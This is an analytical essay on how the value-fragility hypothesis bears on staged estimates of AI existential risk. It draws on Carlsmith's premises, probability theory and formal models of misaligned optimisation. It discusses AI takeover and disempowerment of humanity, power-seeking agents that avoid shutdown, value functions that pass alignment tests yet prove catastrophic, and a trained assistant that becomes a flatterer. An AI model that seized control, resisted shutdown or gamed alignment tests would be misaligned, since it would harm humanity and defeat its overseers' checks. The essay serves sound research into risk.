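# How belief in the fragility of value affects every stage of an AI risk estimate

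## Value fragility and staged risk estimates

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. One common method splits the catastrophe into stages: an AI ends up with the wrong values, it takes control away from humans, and what it does with that control is bad. The estimator gives each stage a probability, assuming the earlier stages have happened, and multiplies the probabilities.

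Value fragility is the philosophical hypothesis that a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values would be worth very little by the right ones. Although the hypothesis includes no date or account of how an AI might come to power, a person who accepts it has reason to raise more than one of the numbers in a staged estimate. It isn't obvious how that would affect the total.

### The claim that value is fragile

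Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the idea in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claims that the future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have inherited human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. By "metamorals" he seems to mean the standards people use to tell whether a change in their morals is an improvement.

Yudkowsky expects critics to call this view parochial, since a galaxy full of creatures nothing like us might find great value in goals of their own. He doesn't object to such a galaxy, and he thinks a future that goes well would have strange beings trading unimaginable goods. But if the future doesn't inherit human values, he expects it to be dull, like a universe tiled with paperclips.

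A paperclip maximiser's values are far from human ones, so a more telling example is a mind that shares almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would find a single highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time, as far out into space as it could reach. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not make it bored. Exploring is useful for nearly every goal, but only up to a point, so most possible goal-maximisers would explore for as long as it was useful, then spend the rest of their time on the best option they had found. He considers the human desire for a steady trickle of novelty, for its own sake, an accident of evolution.

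He gives two more cases of a single omission. In one, a mind values the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend and does neither. In the other, a mind keeps everything except the value of subjective experience and fills the universe with real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. (He admits that he doesn't know whether this last one is possible.)

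The essay also contains a qualification that people tend to drop when they repeat the claim: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". Yudkowsky holds only that more than one possible blow would. He makes a milder claim in a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, which puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of important human qualities. Losing any one of them, he says, would forfeit "most of the expected value of the Future", not all of it. He adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few things. So even in the original statements, some departures from human values are survivable, and it matters a great deal which ones.

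The examples supporting value fragility are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky concedes that the full defence is scattered across about three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. The boredom example assumes extreme optimisation, the pursuit of a goal so powerful that it reaches options far outside ordinary experience. A person with ordinary human powers who never got bored would not threaten the value of the future. The example also doesn't address aiming accuracy, which is how close training brings an AI's values to the intended ones. Someone could accept the whole argument about boredom and still think that engineers will find it easy to include boredom in an AI's values. Later writers have used "value fragility" for several distinct claims, but the hypothesis about strong optimisation and slightly wrong values, called F here, matters most for risk estimates.

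### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is an influential staged estimate. It covers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power over humans because something is wrong with their objectives. Carlsmith considers only what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how power over humans would affect those plans.

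His argument has six premises, each with a probability that takes the earlier ones as true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
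| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The resulting estimate is about 5%. Most of the reduction comes from premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power improperly under any conditions, but he was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves under the conditions it will actually meet. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, which he put at about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humans losing control over everything. He examined the 95% on premise 6 least, remarking that he hadn't thought about it very much. This premise is the closest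 to Yudkowsky's essay, because it concerns the value of a world under the control of such systems. Carlsmith says it could be false if intelligent minds converge on similar goals, or if the AIs turn out to be conscious and happy, or partly aligned.

These numbers are out of date. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. In November 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he described himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than what he took to be the median view there. Even in 2021 he was unsure of the figures. When he used low-end and high-end guesses for the same six premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

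Carlsmith's staged structure has lasted better than his figures. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the review's claims to Carlsmith's premises and keeps human disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate steps. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, which again came to about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions.

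### Conditional probability, independence and common cause

Whether it is legitimate to multiply six numbers like this depends on the words "given the premises above it". The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the share of the cases with B that also have A:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(A|B) = P(A). The probability that both happen is P(A) × P(B) if and only if they are independent.

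The philosopher Hans Reichenbach illustrated events that are not independent with the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company, who usually eat together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to his example. The restaurant serves them tainted food on one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling seriously ill after tainted food and a 10% chance after good food, so each is ill on 17% of nights (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1).

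Both actors are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%, if their illnesses were independent. On the 10% of nights when the food is tainted, both fall ill with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. On the other 90%, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073. The tainted food is a common cause, meaning that it makes both illnesses more likely, and neither actor infects the other. It fully explains the connection, because once we know whether the food was tainted, learning whether one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is.

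Now suppose a doctor hears only that the leading lady is ill. The chance that the food was tainted rises from 10% to 47% (0.08 / 0.17), so the chance that the leading man is ill rises from 17% to 43%. Multiplying 0.17 by 0.43 gives 0.073, the correct chance that both are ill. The wrong answer came from using 17% for the second actor instead of 43%, which takes the first actor's illness into account.

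### Three stages and one uncertain fact

Three stages are enough to show where fragility enters a risk estimate. Misalignment (M) is the stage at which an advanced AI has values that differ from the intended ones. Takeover (T) is the stage at which misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity. Loss (L) is the stage at which the future after takeover is nearly worthless by human standards. The chain rule of probability gives the chance of all three:

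P(M and T and L) = P(M) × P(T|M) × P(L|M,T).

The last factor is the probability of loss given that both misalignment and takeover have happened. The rule is an identity and assumes nothing about independence. Written out with the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side is

P(M) × [P(M and T) / P(M)] × [P(M and T and L) / P(M and T)],

and everything cancels except P(M and T and L). However tightly the stages hang together, the product is exact, provided that each factor really is conditional on the ones before it.

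Carlsmith's premises roughly fit this scheme. The first two become background assumptions that someone can build APS systems and wants to. Premise 3 belongs to M, premise 4 partly to M and partly to T, premise 5 to T, and premise 6 to L. His 2021 figures for premises 3 to 6 multiply to just under 10%, wherever one puts premise 4.

How likely M is depends on how far the AI's values must be from the intended ones. If any difference counts, M is close to certain. Carlsmith counts only flaws in a system's objectives that would lead it to seek power in unintended ways in situations it would actually face, which is a much narrower class and gives a much lower probability. L is more demanding than his sixth premise because it requires the future to be nearly worthless. A future that kept a tenth of its potential value wouldn't meet that standard, but the loss would be drastic enough that it would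 plausibly still be an existential catastrophe.

F affects all three stages. If small errors in values are ruinous, an AI's values must match ours more closely for it to count as safely aligned, which raises M. An AI whose values differ a little from ours may also have more to gain from taking control, because a future run by humans would be worth little by *its* standards, and this can raise T. The future it builds would also be worth less to us, which raises L. Each of these steps is open to dispute, especially the second.

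F is like the tainted food in this story, except that it isn't an event. Food is tainted on some nights and not on others, and a stage manager could keep a log for a season and work out how often. F is a general claim about what strong optimisation does with slightly wrong values, and if it is true, it was true before anyone built a computer. (It may hold for some kinds of error and fail for others, but then the uncertain fact is which kinds.) A probability of 30% for F means that the person giving the number doesn't know whether value is fragile and leans towards thinking that it is not. It doesn't mean that value is fragile in three futures out of ten. Reichenbach's principle concerns events, and his common causes come earlier in time than their effects, so F is a common cause only in a looser sense than his.

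The doctor's reasoning applies here too. Suppose an estimator is unsure about F and thinks that F makes misalignment more likely. If misalignment then occurs, that is some evidence for F, just as the leading lady's illness was evidence about the food, and the estimator should raise the chances of takeover and loss accordingly. Uncertainty about F therefore links the stages. This particular link disappears for someone already certain that F is true or false, because misalignment would not change their view of F.

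Other links would remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that common causes don't always satisfy Reichenbach's conditions, one of which is that the effects become independent once the cause is known. F could not satisfy that condition here, because takeover by a misaligned AI requires a misaligned AI.

Carlsmith warned that people find it hard to imagine really updating on the truth of earlier premises, so the premises "may get treated as less correlated than they are". If an estimator writes P(T|M) but judges how likely takeover is without updating on M, the total may come out too low.

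A critic might fairly have the opposite worry, that someone who accepts fragility is counting one idea as if it were three. Suppose that someone who rejects fragility gives each of the three stages 50%, and someone who accepts it gives each stage 80%. Multiplying the stages gives the first person 12.5% and the second 51%, about four times as much, and the whole gap comes from a single disputed premise. Does one belief that raises all three factors distort their product, or is the higher total simply what follows if the belief is true?

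## Different claims that go by the name of value fragility

The jump from 12.5% to 51% depended on one belief causing all three increases. In practice people use "fragile" for several different beliefs, so an estimate can contain three premises that share only a name. If the doctor hears that "the food" made the leading lady ill, the doctor learns nothing about the leading man if he ate his own sandwiches that night. Likewise, F is a common cause of M, T and L only if it stands for the same claim at every stage.

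### Four claims

In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith separated a number of claims that people tend to run together when they argue about AI risk. Four of them matter here:

- Sensitivity: if two value systems differ even slightly, a future optimised intensely for one will be worth little by the other.
- Divergence on reflection: two minds with slightly different desires and convictions would still disagree, at least somewhat, after thinking their values through.
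- Extreme optimisation in practice: real agents with mature technology will pursue their goals hard enough for sensitivity to matter.
- Poor aim: training leaves an AI's values a long way from the intended ones.

The sensitivity claim is F, except that Carlsmith's version applies in both directions. Poor aim is a reason for worry whether or not the sensitivity claim is true. Even if a fairly wide range of values would lead to good outcomes, developers might still miss it.

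Any one of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. For example, sensitivity could be true because a mind without boredom would ruin any future it optimised to the limit, even if engineers manage to include boredom, thoughtful minds end up agreeing, and every AI stops when the results are good enough. Sensitivity would do no harm in that world, because it is only a claim about what would happen if a certain error were combined with enough power.

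Divergence can occur without the other kinds of fragility. Suppose two friends reflect for a thousand years and end up giving slightly different weights to beauty and happiness. Each finds the other's ideal future almost as good as their own. Neither wants to push anything to extremes, and the AIs they train turn out much as they intended.

An example of extreme optimisation alone might be an AI that fills every galaxy it can reach with flourishing lives and misjudges how good each life is by at most one per cent. Its values are close to the intended ones, its small error loses little value, and the people it serves all reach the same values on reflection.

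Poor aim can occur alone, as when a company trains an assistant to be honest and gets a flatterer. In this example, a nearly honest assistant would have done nearly as well as an honest one, everyone agrees on reflection that flattery is worse, and the assistant has no power to remake the world.

Sensitivity and divergence together imply that you should expect little from *another human's* ideal future, which is a problem for anyone who uses a human-run future as the standard of comparison. Sensitivity without divergence is still dangerous if an AI never reflects. An AI that makes paperclips will go on making them, even if more thought would have changed its goal.

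Carlsmith suspects that similar values lead to very different outcomes only under fairly extreme optimisation. An AI that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd concepts of all three, would behave much like a properly trained one in ordinary situations. Their behaviour would reliably differ only if they searched for options far outside those situations. He also doubts that every powerful agent will search that hard. An agent might get 99% of what it wants from a small share of the available resources, or care about how it acts as well as the results.

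An estimator might rely on three premises, raising M because training aims badly, T because powerful agents will optimise extremely, and L because outcomes are sensitive. Suppose, as before, that each stage has a probability of 80% if its premise is true and 50% if it is false, and that each premise has an even chance of being true. If the three premises are unrelated, each stage has a probability of 65%, and the total is 0.65³, or about 27%. If one premise governs all three stages, the total is the average of 0.8³ and 0.5³, or about 32%. Treating three unrelated premises as one would therefore overstate the total by about four percentage points.

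### Turner and Wentworth on what fragility measures

Even the sensitivity claim is incomplete until someone specifies what counts as a slight difference in values. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, the researcher Katja Grace questioned the argument from fragility. She pointed out that if AI doesn't take over abruptly, a lot depends on how hard its errors push the world away from good futures compared with how hard people can push back. Her essay led to a useful disagreement between the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and John Wentworth about what the question is.

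Turner reviewed the essay and the comments on it, and thought people were arguing past one another. He calls fragility a sensitivity measure. Given a starting situation and some dynamics (the process that turns the situation into an outcome), it measures how much the outcome's value to humans changes when one disturbs something. The answer depends on what one disturbs. Altering the training of an AI that is still learning human values is different from altering the goal that a finished AI maximises.

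Whether value is fragile also depends on the dynamics, because a maximiser and a milder system could start from the same flawed picture of human values and produce very different worlds. Turner imagines two people who agree about how far an AI's values are from ours. One expects a single maximiser to take over quickly and calls value fragile. The other expects a slow transition with many imperfect systems, whose incentives stop anything from going too wrong, and calls value robust.

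Wentworth wanted to keep the dynamics out of the definition. He thinks the concept is useful because the question of whether value is fragile comes up within many larger questions, so someone can answer it once and reuse the answer. He calls it a gear, meaning a part that stays the same when the model around it changes. He therefore puts the differences between scenarios into a distance metric, a rule for how far apart two things are, and asks under which metrics value is fragile. Each scenario has its own metric. If one AI takes over suddenly, the relevant metric probably depends on what that AI treats as similar. In an economy of competing AI-run companies, two outcomes might count as close if they are equally profitable.

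Turner asked whether this brought the dynamics back in. Wentworth replied by restating the problem in terms of the right values and slightly different ones, both defined over states of the world. He asked when the best reachable state according to the different values is also nearly the best according to the right ones. Turner liked this version, though he hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find. It assumes that the AI goes to the best state it can reach, so it leaves out systems that optimize more mildly.

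The part of Wentworth's argument that a staged estimate can reuse is its account of what a common cause has to be. But an estimator can carry a common cause from one stage to the next only if the metric of closeness stays the same. For example, developers can measure how often an AI's judgements differ from theirs on a sample of cases. If an estimator raises M because values that are close in that sense can still be dangerous, then at L the estimator should ask about a future optimised for values that are close in that same sense. The estimator could easily picture an AI that is nearly right about everything instead, but that uses a different metric and leads to the opposite answer.

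### Errors that are small everywhere, and errors that are small on average

Let u(x) be the true value of an option x, and v(x) the value that an AI assigns to it. Suppose that u and v differ by at most ε on every option. Let a be the best option by u, and b the best option by v, which the AI chooses. Then

u(b) ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ u(a) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because b is the best option by v, and the other two follow from the limit on the error. So optimising the wrong function loses at most 2ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02. It reaches 0.02 if, for example, a is worth 0.80 and b is worth 0.78, but the AI values both at 0.79 and picks b.

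The proof holds no matter how strongly the AI optimises, provided that the limit on the error covers every option the AI can reach. If "slightly wrong" means slightly wrong about every one of those options, and ε is small compared with the value at stake, F is false.

*On the fragility of values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to show how easy it is to mix up different measures of how close two sets of values are. Let the right values U be the smallest of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, so that a world is good only if it has all of them. Let V be the same with autonomy left out. An AI that maximises V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U is likely to be zero. V is close to U if we count the 99 components they share, but very far from it if we measure the largest error on any world. By contrast, if we add to U some unrelated quantity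 W that always lies between 0 and 1, an AI maximising the sum loses at most one unit of U. The post concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them and fairly robust once they are written correctly into a utility function.

But training can only sample the options, and a sample mostly gives information about the average error. A small average error gives no protection like the 2ε bound. Suppose the AI rates a million options, all correctly except the worst, which it rates as perfect. The average error is at most one millionth of the rating scale, yet the AI chooses the worst option. In general, with N options and an average error of δ, the error on a single option can be as large as Nδ. An optimiser is much more likely to pick such an option than chance would be, because it selects the option with the highest rating, and a badly overrated option may well have it.

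This example shows Turner's point about dynamics. A quantiliser chooses at random from some top fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. If it uses the top 1%, which here is 10,000 options, it picks the disaster with a probability of one in 10,000, while the maximiser, which has the same values, picks it every time.

### When a catastrophic value function can pass the test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask what kind of test would exclude such functions. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function g meets some condition for similarity to the human value function f, and then let it optimise the world. An optimiser takes g, a starting probability distribution over world states, and a number k for optimising power, and returns a new distribution. When k is zero, the distribution doesn't change.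 As k rises, the expected value of g never falls, and as k goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the states that g ranks highest.

They call g η-catastrophic for f if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution,

lim sup E[f] ≤ η as k → ∞,

where η is some number below the highest value that f can reach. In words, with enough optimising power, the expected value to humans ends up no higher than η. If η is the value of the worst state in the model, g is catastrophic without qualification. The definition is demanding, since every optimiser has to lead to the bad result. But it is also relative. If the worst state available is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a catastrophic function leads to 0.6, which is a long way from the near-worthlessness that L requires.

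Their simplest world has finitely many states, and g passes the test if it disagrees with f on at most a share β of them. Theorem 4.1 covers the case where humans don't rate all states equally and give none of them a perfect 1. A catastrophic g can then pass if and only if β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. If β is smaller, g can't disagree with f on even one state, so the two are identical. If β is 1/|X| or more, g can match f everywhere except at the worst state and give that state a rating of 1.

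Theorem 4.2 allows some states to be perfect and requires f to take at least three different values. The threshold for β rises to (the number of perfect states + 1)/|X|. If some state were perfect under both f and g, an optimiser could choose it and the outcome would be good for humans, so a catastrophic g has to give the wrong value to every perfect state and at least one other. With 1,000 states, 200 of them perfect, the test excludes catastrophic functions as long as β is below 20.1%. Functions that are bad under some optimisers and fine under others can still pass.

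For example, Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Both trains should go straight. If only one turns, it loses some time, but if both turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

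The agent is right about three settings out of four, so it passes whenever β is at least 1/4. The paper's Boltzmann optimiser multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × g) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected value to humans is 0.50 at first. It falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and to less than 0.01 at k = 50. The largest error in the table is 1.0, so the 2ε bound is no help. A bigger railway makes the test harder to design, because each new switch doubles the number of settings. With twenty switches there are over a million, and the test would have to rule out even a single mistake among them.

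In the continuous version of the model, a state is a point in an n-dimensional box instead of an item in a finite list, and f and g are continuous functions that each reach both 0 and 1. The agent passes if the probability that f and g differ by more than α, at a point drawn from some sampling density, is less than β. By Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic g can pass for *every* f and every α and β between 0 and 1. The construction adds a thin spike to f at its lowest point, so that the worst state becomes the agent's favourite, with some adjustments elsewhere. For any β, the spike can be made thin enough for the agent to pass.

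This assumes that spikes can be as steep as necessary. If there were a limit on how fast f and g could change from one state to the next, a tall spike would need a minimum width, and a strict enough test that sampled every region would catch it. But such a limit would help little in a world with many dimensions, because a spike one tenth as wide as the box in each of 100 dimensions takes up only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the box's volume.

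The third version is closest to Yudkowsky's essay, because it builds human value out of attributes. The agent's values increase with every attribute that humans care about, so they don't leave out boredom or anything else, but the agent may trade the attributes off at different rates. The paper assumes that the set of possible combinations is bounded. The agent will then end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. According to Theorem 6.1, an η-catastrophic agent of this kind exists if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to humans. The paper's example is an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and the satisfaction of the customers. For some weightings of the two, it prefers to serve as many meals as possible and leave every customer unsatisfied.

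The size of this loss depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose humans value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b, with neither attribute below zero. If the possible states satisfy a + b ≤ 1, the agent chooses a = 0 and b = 1, and humans get half of the best available value. If they satisfy a² + b² ≤ 1, the agent chooses a mixture of both attributes, and humans get 80%. Even the worst possible weighting leaves humans with about 45% in the second case, because no point on that frontier is worth less to them. Humans would lose everything only if a state on the frontier were also the worst possible state for them. Cross and colleagues show that this is possible but regard the shapes that allow it as fairly unnatural.

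### Leaving a value out

An older model, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), deals with missing attributes. In it, a robot optimises a proxy for human values that depends on some of the attributes people care about and ignores the rest. The attributes compete for limited resources. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum (Theorem 1), because otherwise the robot could lower one further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

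"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, total value rises for a while, levels off, and then drops quickly. It ends up lower than it started, as it does with any other pair of the four attributes.

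Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The main one is compactness, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. If this holds and some ignored attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push human value below any level you name. This result is stronger than what Cross and colleagues prove because it covers every incomplete proxy, while they prove only that some bad function can pass.

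The result also depends on leaving the robot alone with a fixed goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can hold the ignored attributes constant, a suitable proxy becomes safe to optimise. Humans can also keep replacing the proxy with one based on whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement for as long as some attributes matter more than others, if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Value rises even though the proxy is always incomplete, which clearly illustrates Turner's claim that fragility depends on the dynamics.

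The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds the model insightful but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. He uses a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y, where true value is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and resources limit the world to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), with a value of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't separate harmful optimisation from harmless. Theorem 2 needs attributes that can fall a long way, and beauty in this world can't fall below zero.

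Neth also thinks compactness is too strong, because it rules out any value function with a floor, and there may well be a limit to how bad things can get. He maps the total x + y into a range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. Compactness then fails, but maximising happiness does the same damage as before.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best state keeps at least one ignored feature above its minimum, in which case maximising the proxy can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum today and every state that minimises it is worse than today, in which case maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. Both conditions are easier to believe than compactness, but they imply less. In the example with happiness and beauty, ignoring beauty altogether still leaves 64% of the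 best possible value. An estimator can therefore accept Minimal Balance, or even Actual Balance, and agree that optimising a proxy is a mistake without accepting F.

### From existence to probability

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic functions can pass certain tests, but they also acknowledge that they do not prove training is likely to produce one. They describe the function with the thin spike as "not particularly natural". An estimate of L needs a probability, and the existence of a bad case is compatible with almost any probability.

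Suppose a world has a million possible states, none worth more than 0.9 to humans, and training gets 99% of the ratings exactly right. If each of the 10,000 wrong ratings is off by at most 0.01, the 2ε bound applies and a maximiser loses at most 0.02. If the wrong ratings are instead random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to the real values, about 1,000 of them will be above 0.9. The state the agent rates highest will then almost certainly be a misrated one, and on average it will be no better than a state picked at random. That result will probably be worthless if nearly all possible states are, but if a typical state is worth half as much as the best, it will be disappointing but far from worthless.

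Both agents pass the same test, and Theorem 4.1 shows that a catastrophic function could have passed it too. The agents differ in the pattern of errors that training tends to leave.

One plausible source of a single isolated error is confusing a means with an end. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the reward is correct everywhere except at an instrumental goal, something worth reaching only because of what it leads to. A small reward for being there can be enough to make an agent that maximises its average reward stay there for good, like a person who saves up for a house and never buys one. This confusion is easy to fall into, so such errors may not be far-fetched. But the result holds for suitably chosen numbers, and we can't infer from it how often real training goes wrong in this way.

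Getting a probability would require a prior, a starting distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Cross and colleagues consider one that favours simple functions, since there is some evidence that machine-learning models tend to learn these. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to write it down (strictly, on a choice of universal Turing machine), so changing the language can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes. A useful estimate would require knowing which functions count as simple for a real training process, which is a question about aiming accuracy as much as about fragility.

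## How fragility affects the chances of misalignment and takeover

Anyone who estimates M is guessing which values training produces and how often. F affects that guess through an argument about how large a target training has to hit.

### The small-target argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Only a tiny region of possible values is acceptable, in the sense that an AI could pursue them with great power and the future would still go well.
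2. Training leaves an AI's values near that region but rarely inside it.
3. An AI whose values lie outside the region is misaligned.

If all three premises are true, M is likely. F supports premise 1. Premise 3 defines how far off an AI has to be to count as misaligned here. Premise 2 is about how accurately we can aim, and F gives us no reason to believe it.

People often skip over premise 2. Some appeal instead to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a superintelligent AI could have almost any goal. In his 2024 essay on value fragility, Carlsmith points out that a gun can also shoot at many targets, but that doesn't mean nobody can aim one. He suspects that something like F usually supplies the missing support, by making bad goals the default and good ones a narrow exception. Even then, a small target is hard to hit only if our aim is too imprecise for its size.

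Let D be the distance between the AI's values and the intended ones, on some metric that stays fixed, and let t be the tolerance, the largest distance at which the values are still acceptable. Then P(M) = P(D > t). If F is true the tolerance is some small number t₁, and if F is false it is a larger number t₂. Suppose also that F tells us nothing about D. (This isn't quite safe, since developers who believed F might train more carefully.) Then

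P(M|F) − P(M|not F) = P(t₁ < D ≤ t₂).

So F raises the chance of misalignment by the chance that training lands between the two tolerances. Here are three invented views about how accurately training hits its target.

| Training aims | D within t₁ | D between t₁ and t₂ | D beyond t₂ | P(M) if F is true | P(M) if F is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly | 1% | 4% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Fairly well | 10% | 60% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
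| Very well | 95% | 4% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

F adds the most percentage points to P(M) for an estimator who expects training to narrowly miss the intended values. It adds almost nothing for one who thinks training is very inaccurate, because P(M) is already high. For one who thinks training is very accurate, F adds only four points but multiplies P(M) by five. Because a staged estimate multiplies its factors, the total could also rise fivefold.

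### Counting possible values

Premise 2 can't be replaced with a count. Even if acceptable values are a tiny share of all possible values, it doesn't follow that a trained AI will probably have unacceptable ones. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes a similar inference, which starts from a result that Alex Turner, who calls fragility a sensitivity measure, proved with colleagues in 2021. They showed that under most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the states of its world, the agent does best by keeping its options open. Shutdown closes off every option, so most of the shuffled agents avoid it.

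Thorstad (2026) replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent maximises its own values, not a shuffled version of them. To learn anything about real agents from the shuffled versions, we'd have to assume that a slightly different design or training environment could easily have produced any of them.

He illustrates this with a case he calls Dreamland, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a patient agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and it goes to the one it values most. If we assign ten different rewards to these states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the assignments, so 90% of the agents avoid it. If we replace shutdown with 81 states in which the agent can only count sheep, and which it can never leave, one of these gets the highest reward in 81 out of every 90 assignments, so 90% of the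 agents choose to count sheep forever.

If the count were good evidence about real AIs, we could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably see 81 ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. But as Thorstad says, anyone who makes this objection has given up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

The same trick works on value systems. We could list ten thousand paperclip maximisers that differ only in the shape of the clip, which would shrink the acceptable share of the list without changing any laboratory's training. The small-target argument therefore needs a probability distribution over the values that training actually produces.

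Thorstad also objects that "misaligned" is too broad. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, and it wouldn't be surprising if developers built one. The argument for catastrophe requires a much larger error, such as an AI that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humans, or one that values another goal so highly that it outweighs everything else. He argues that examples of training gone wrong don't show errors this large.

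Someone who accepts F can reply that the green-tea error might be enough under extreme optimisation, but that depends on the error. If the AI's extra liking for tea can never exceed 1% of the scale of value, the 2ε bound caps the loss at 2%. If the liking keeps growing with every cup and nothing else does, the AI may eventually care about little but tea.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

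The best-known recent case for near-certain misalignment is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its thesis, as *IABIED Book Review* gives it, is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replied that November. He sets out the book's central argument roughly like this:

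1. AIs built with anything like current techniques will have a complex tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What an AI like this most wants is a world that is basically valueless to humans.
3. A superintelligent AI like this will be able to take over the world and optimise hard for what it wants.

So if anyone builds one, it will take over and create a nearly worthless world. Premise 1 is about M, premise 2 is most relevant to L, and premise 3 to T.

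Carlsmith sees this argument as a descendant of an older one with the same structure, but with "motivations that aren't exactly right" in place of the book's "strange, alien drives". The book's argument mostly doesn't depend on F, but the older one does, because only F makes motivations that are "not exactly right" as bad as "alien" ones.

In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explains that the book doesn't rely heavily on the fragility of value because current technology is too poor to produce a close miss, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music. He expects training to get a few terms of the AI's values roughly right on the training data, but he expects the AI's favourite outcome elsewhere to be far from what anyone hoped for. This view belongs in the "badly" row of the table, where P(M) is 95% even if F is false. An estimator who takes P(M) from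 the book therefore has little reason to raise it further because of F.

Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans ended up wanting other things. How much those wants differed from passing on genes became clear only with new technology, such as condoms and ice cream. Ice cream would have been hard to predict from the diet of our ancestors.

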